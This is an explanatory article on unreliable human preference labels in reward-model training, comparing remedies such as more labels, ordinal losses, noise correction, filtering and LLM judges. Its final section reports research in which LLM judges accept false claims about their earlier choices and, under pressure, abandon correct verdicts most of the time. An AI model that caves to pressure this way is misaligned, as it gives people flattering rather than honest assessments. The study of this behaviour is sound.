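Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors barely affect training and that others speed it up. Their analysis covers policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for chatbots. In the simplest case, the push on each response is

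probability of writing it × (its reward − the current average reward).

A response becomes more likely when its reward is above the average, and the increase is larger for responses the chatbot already writes often.

Two kinds of scoring error are mostly harmless. If a poor response gets the wrong score but still scores below the average, training will usually make the chatbot less likely to write it anyway. An error on a response that the chatbot almost never writes also has little effect, because the response's low probability makes the training update tiny.

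An error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre response, because training can otherwise get stuck on that response for a long time. Suppose a chatbot writes a mediocre answer 20% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, and their true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 for the excellent one, so the push towards the mediocre answer is about 17 times as strong.

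If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, and only the excellent answer is above it. Training then moves straight toward the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

A reward model can also slow training by mistakenly giving a bad response a mediocre score. The chatbot may then keep producing that response for a while, even though the best response still scores higher.

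The proofs assume a much simpler system than a real chatbot, with a single prompt and exact knowledge of how each change affects the average reward. But Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only for following both worked better for some pairs of instructions.

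To test whether the theory improves predictions, they tuned four language models of up to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the outcome better, but its correlation with the improvement in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

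These correlations are lower than the 0.77 from PPE's experiment, but the two studies measured quality differently. Shang and colleagues mainly used ArmoRM as the judge, and a version of that reward model ranked only fifth of nine when Arena users judged the chatbots. They found similar trends when a GPT model was the judge. No study has repeated PPE's test with human voters and enough reward models to establish how strong the relationship is.

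## What can be done about unreliable labels?

The right remedy depends on why the labels are unreliable. Collecting more labels averages out careless clicks, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators make. When annotators want different things, there may be no mistake to correct, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main drawback |
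|---|---|---|
| Labeling more pairs | Random errors | Doesn't show how divided people are |
| More annotators per pair | Measuring disagreement | Fewer pairs for the same money |
| Recording ties and strength | Close pairs | Annotators use the scale differently |
| Noise-corrected loss | Random flips at a constant rate | The rate is hard to estimate |
| Filtering | Careless or mistaken labels | Can remove close pairs and minority views |
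| Predicting the spread of opinion | Diverging preferences | Needs several labels per training pair |
| LLM judges | The cost of labeling | Judges have biases of their own |

### More pairs or more annotators?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how the Skywork team built the training data for its reward models, estimates that a labeled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. At those prices, labeling 10,000 pairs once each costs $1,000 to $7,000. Settling one close pair, with a 55–45 split, would cost $105 to $735, because Lee's standard requires about 1,050 votes.

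With a fixed budget, a developer usually learns more from new pairs than from extra labels on old ones. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed response, and this share varies from pair to pair. With *k* labels on each of *n* pairs, the variance of the estimated average is

*v*/*n* + *w*/(*nk*) = (*kv* + *w*)/(*nk*),

where *v* is the variance between pairs and *w* is the average variance among labels on the same pair. The budget fixes *nk*, so the variance is lowest when *k* is 1. For example, suppose the average share is 55%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between pairs. Then 10,000 labels on different pairs give a standard error of 0.50 points, while five labels on each of 2,000 pairs give 0.64 points.

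Studies of other labeling tasks have also mostly found that labeling more items works better than collecting more labels per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings of competing systems were consistently more stable when annotators rated a set of documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated different ways of allocating a budget for emotion labels. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 cases tested, and significantly better in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but less each time. On one dataset, the first extra label lowered the log loss of predictions by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

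*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which uses datasets of safety and toxicity ratings, instead recommends collecting more ratings per item as an efficient way to get statistically significant results. It also recommends measures that account for the whole spread of ratings, which a single label per item can't show. For reward modeling, this suggests collecting one label per pair for most of the training data and several per pair for a smaller test set, where the developer needs to know how divided people are.

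Developers can also choose annotators more carefully. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers judge replies to people's concerns about vaccines. After the first round, they invited back only the top 8% of workers, raised pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, and added bonuses and personal feedback. Agreement rose from 57.3% to 73.2%. But the second round also used replies from larger language models, which may have been easier or harder to compare. And because the researchers picked the workers whose answers on a set of examples best matched their own, some of the gain may come from choosing workers who shared the researchers' views.

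A developer can instead collect pairs of responses that differ more in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how often annotators label pairs correctly under a simple model, in which β is the annotators' ability and σ is the typical difference in quality between two responses. Annotators are right about 67.5% of the time when β²σ² is 1 and 77.8% when it is 4, so doubling the differences in quality helps as much as doubling annotators' ability. However, a reward model trained on large differences may not learn to recognize small ones.

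### Side-by-side choices or separate ratings?

In their first round, Stureborg and colleagues also tested two labeling formats. Agreement was 57.3% when workers compared two replies side by side and 44.2% when they rated each reply from 1 to 5, partly because separate ratings produced ties in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% for direct comparison.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found a much smaller difference. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness collection and half from the harmlessness one. Two graduate students judged each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

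| Measure | Separate ratings | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

With direct comparison, annotators gave the same verdict slightly more often, but they also preferred opposite responses more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that neither format gives clearly better data.

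The same person gave the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time, and most pairs with large disagreements in one format did not have them in the other (an overlap of 0.25). Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same format. In the memory study, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days with no change of format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. Combining the labels from both formats barely improved agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45 for all the labels and 0.44 for the side-by-side labels alone.

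### How a model can use ties and strength

Many developers collect ties and strength ratings and then ignore them. *ResponseRank*, for example, dropped MultiPref's ties from training and testing. A plain Bradley-Terry loss also treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label, so it can push two responses' scores far apart even when the annotator found them close.

Developers have tried several simple fixes that use the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger score gap for stronger preferences by subtracting a margin of up to 3 from the gap before calculating the loss. NVIDIA multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength. Others turned each strength into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Developers have to choose the numbers in all three methods.

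Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn them. Their ordinal loss divides the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each label from "B much better" to "A much better". If an interval runs from *l* to *u*, the probability of its label at score gap *d* is

σ(*u* − *d*) − σ(*l* − *d*),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries together. It also penalizes large boundaries, because otherwise a model that fits every label could lower its loss forever by scaling everything up.

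The table shows the probabilities if the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Score gap | B much better | B better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 32% | 50% |

If the label is "A slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises on either side. A label of "tie" pulls the gap toward zero. So one annotator's label can limit the gap, which an ordinary choice of A can't do.

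Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The version of the ordinal loss with boundaries symmetric around zero had the best average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, one of the simpler fixes did in four, and another version of the ordinal loss did in one. On RewardBench, for example, the symmetric version beat the best simple fix by 84.3% to 80.2% with Llama but lost by 77.9% to 80.0% with Mistral. Gaps of this size may partly reflect variation between training runs.

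The ordinal loss predicted preference strength better than fitting boundaries to an already trained model. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal loss predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at best 16.1% and 48.7% for the fitted boundaries.

They also report that when the ordinal model ranked two responses wrongly, the average gap in scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This is harder to interpret, because a model whose scores are all closer together will have smaller gaps even if it is no better calibrated.

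### Correcting for random flips

Random flips shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns, as the tests with swapped labels showed. If annotators flip a fraction *e* of labels at random and a share *p* of people prefer response A, the share of labels that favor A is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. When *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2, that share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The correction is to include the flips in the model's prediction. The Bradley-Terry model estimates *p* as σ(*d*), so the probability of the recorded label becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)σ(*d*), where *d* is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. The corrected loss is

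loss = −log(*e* + (1 − 2*e*)σ(*d*)).

With many labels on this pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted rate matches the observed 0.74. That requires σ(*d*) = (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, which is the true share.

The corrected loss also limits how much one wrong label can change the scores. With the ordinary loss, a label's pull on the scores has a strength of 0.88 if the chosen response scores 2 points below the other, and 0.99 if it scores 5 points below. With *e* = 0.2, the corrected loss reduces these to 0.23 and 0.02. A label that strongly contradicts the model is then more likely to be a flip than a real preference, so it has little effect on training.

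This correction works only if every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose half the pairs are clear and have no flipped labels, while the other half are close and annotators flip 40% of the labels. The average flip rate is 20%, but using it for every pair overcorrects the clear pairs and undercorrects the close ones.

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 90% | 60% |
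| Labels flipped | 0% | 40% |
| Labels that favor A | 90% | 52% |
| Estimate after correcting for 20% | 117% | 53% |

On the clear pairs, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows because no share can exceed 100%, so the model becomes overconfident. On the close pairs, the correction recovers only a small part of the real preference.

The flip rate is also hard to estimate. If 74% of labels favor A, it may be that 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, or that 74% prefer A and no labels are flipped. In the second case, correcting for a 20% flip rate would treat most of the people who prefer B as having made a mistake. The correction also does not help with errors that annotators share, such as the framing effects Wu describes.

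### Removing labels that don't fit

Another approach is to use the model's own predictions to choose which labels to ignore. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* presents SelectiveRM, a method for finding labels that disagree with predictions for similar texts. Optimal transport matches the items in two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here, one set contains the responses with their labels, and the other contains the same responses with the model's predicted scores. The mismatch between two items is the squared distance between numerical representations of their texts, plus the difference between the label and the prediction.

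If the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, the method matches the 80% of the data that is easiest to match and leaves out the rest for that training step. A response with a low label is hard to match if the model gives high scores to all similar responses. The method repeats the matching as the model's predictions change.

In the main test, the researchers flipped training labels in three public datasets and measured the mean squared error against unaltered ratings.

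| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Correction that assumes uniform flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best existing method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The uniform correction helped only slightly, which supports the argument that errors depend on the example. SelectiveRM did best, but earlier methods had already achieved most of the improvement. The test also used ratings of individual responses, converted to labels of above or below average, so it doesn't directly show how well the method works on preference pairs.

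The method assumes that similar texts should have similar labels. This is a problem when a small difference matters, such as a bug in one of two otherwise identical programs. Their representations may be nearly the same, so the method could discard a correct label because it differs from the other program's label.

To show how common label errors are, the researchers also ran an existing tool called Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

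These percentages are poor estimates of how often annotators were wrong. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, twice the 160,800 pairs in its training data, so the tool apparently judged chosen and rejected responses separately. A tool that sees only one response at a time would flag many labels where a good response lost to a better one or a bad response beat a worse one, even if every annotator had chosen correctly.

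### Should developers drop close or disputed pairs?

Developers can also drop close pairs before training, on the argument that a single label on such a pair is nearly random, so these pairs add little and may mislead the model. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the side-by-side pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total, agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.43 to 0.72. Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so this isn't evidence that a reward model would improve.

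Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous pairs in a simulation. In 10% to 80% of the pairs, they replaced the true chance of choosing A with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. The more pairs they changed, the more true reward the resulting model lost, and they suggest that filtering may be necessary. However, they replaced useful labels with almost useless ones. The experiment doesn't show whether deleting the changed pairs would have been better than keeping them, or what happens with real close pairs, whose labels still contain some information about which response is better.

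Skywork's results better support checking data before using it. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. A model with eight billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the checked data), outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would cost at most $350,000 at the top price of $0.70 per pair, and an automatic process handled the rest. The team combined several kinds of checking, so the results don't show whether removing close pairs caused the gain.

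The main objection to removing close pairs is that a reward model trained only on obvious differences may be unable to tell similar responses apart. This matters in best-of-N and reinforcement learning, where the reward model mostly compares responses from the same chatbot, which are often similar in quality.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, with a limited labeling budget, it was better to label pairs with small predicted score gaps and to spend more of the budget in the early rounds of training. But the experiments used simulated annotators and assumed that a close pair costs no more to label than a clear one. Real annotators may take longer on close pairs and still make more mistakes, so the advantage of choosing them could be smaller in practice.

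Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested filtering on human judgments of a simulated two-legged robot. Fifty people judged each of 200 pairs of the robot's movements, choosing the better example of standing, walking or running. After discarding 27 pairs that most people couldn't judge, the researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random, and then used each model to train the robot. In the table, a score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

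| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping only the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than keeping random pairs on two tasks and about the same on the third. One possible reason is that the random pairs covered a wider range of movements. Keeping only the lowest-agreement pairs did worst on every task, so a mixture seems better than either extreme.

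This evidence applies only loosely to chatbots. Each label was the majority choice of 50 people, so even the disputed pairs had fairly reliable labels, and there were fewer errors to filter out. A developer can't measure agreement in a chatbot dataset with only one label per pair.

Agreement is also an imperfect guide to which labels are wrong. If almost all annotators miss the same factual error, they mostly agree, so the pair stays in the data. But a filter may remove the pair if half of them notice the error, along with the only labels that could have taught the model about it. Dropping disputed pairs also removes many of the cases where people disagree about style or when a chatbot should refuse.

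Developers can collect more labels on disputed pairs instead of deleting them, but this may not settle the dispute. When Dsouza and Kovatchev added the labels from separate ratings to their disputed side-by-side pairs, agreement (alpha) rose from −0.69 to −0.11. The strong disagreement disappeared, but the annotators still agreed no more than they would by chance.

### Predicting how divided people are

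Zhang and colleagues keep the disagreement and train the reward model to predict it. Their distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ, for how much people like it on average, and a standard deviation σ, for how much their opinions vary. The difference between two responses' scores then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

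σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses alike. In training, the researchers set it higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predictions to match the proportion of annotators who gave each label.

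Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 8% of people significantly prefer A and almost nobody significantly prefers B. If both are 2, it predicts 36% and 24%. With a single score for each response, the gap would be 0.5 in both cases.

The researchers again used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each model identified pairs that strongly divided annotators. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on combined labels. Its pairwise accuracy was about the same, at 66.4% against 66.3%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many annotators would give each mark scored 0.648, but its accuracy was about two points lower than the Bradley-Terry model's.

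The gain looks large partly because the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided. If a developer sets the threshold so that 10% of the other pairs are wrongly flagged, the model will catch about 19% of the divided ones, assuming its ratings are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Only about one flagged pair in five would be strongly divided, compared with one in nine overall.

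Predicting how divided people would be about responses may still be useful for finding examples to check by hand. WildBench tests chatbots using an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 model to rank WildBench's prompts by how divided it predicted people would be about the responses, then read the 50 ranked highest. In 21, some chatbots had answered and others had refused, and the judge preferred the answer every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were unclear. A developer could remove such prompts from the test or write a policy for them.

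### Replacing people with LLM judges

LLM judges are much cheaper than people. If a model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to judge a pair, each label costs $0.002. Skywork's estimate for a human label is 50 to 350 times as much. A judge that writes out long reasons costs more, but it can still label millions of pairs without the fatigue that affects human labelers.

Judges don't always repeat their own verdicts, though. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each, with the same prompt and settings, on 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot test with human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases, which means that two of its runs matched on at most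 about 74% of cases on average.

The variation comes from random sampling as the model writes its answer. Turning sampling off makes the verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. In a related task, checking whether summaries were faithful to their sources, Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% in single runs with sampling, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% by majority vote of three runs. Majority voting improved the other two models' scores by more than two points, but it tripled the cost. Newer models may be more consistent, and the differences among these three suggest that consistency varies a lot between models.

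Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence that they are right about what people prefer. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred language models' preferences from which response each model assigned a higher probability. Two unrelated models, from Mistral and Meta, agreed with each other with a weighted kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.43 among the human annotators. But the models' labels matched people's only moderately, and they disagreed on different pairs. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, with at most eight billion parameters. Still, any models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and adding more judges would then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

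Wu also tested whether judges stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked them to say more about why it was better. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

Some models relied on their earlier explanations to notice the mistake. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly worse at noticing it, though six still objected nearly every time.

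Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another test, Wu correctly stated which response a model had chosen but pressed it to change its mind, and the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. An ordinary labeling run avoids both problems because the developer records the first verdict and never questions it. They matter more when a developer asks judges to review their own verdicts or debate each other. The models in Wu's study were most likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their original preference was weak.
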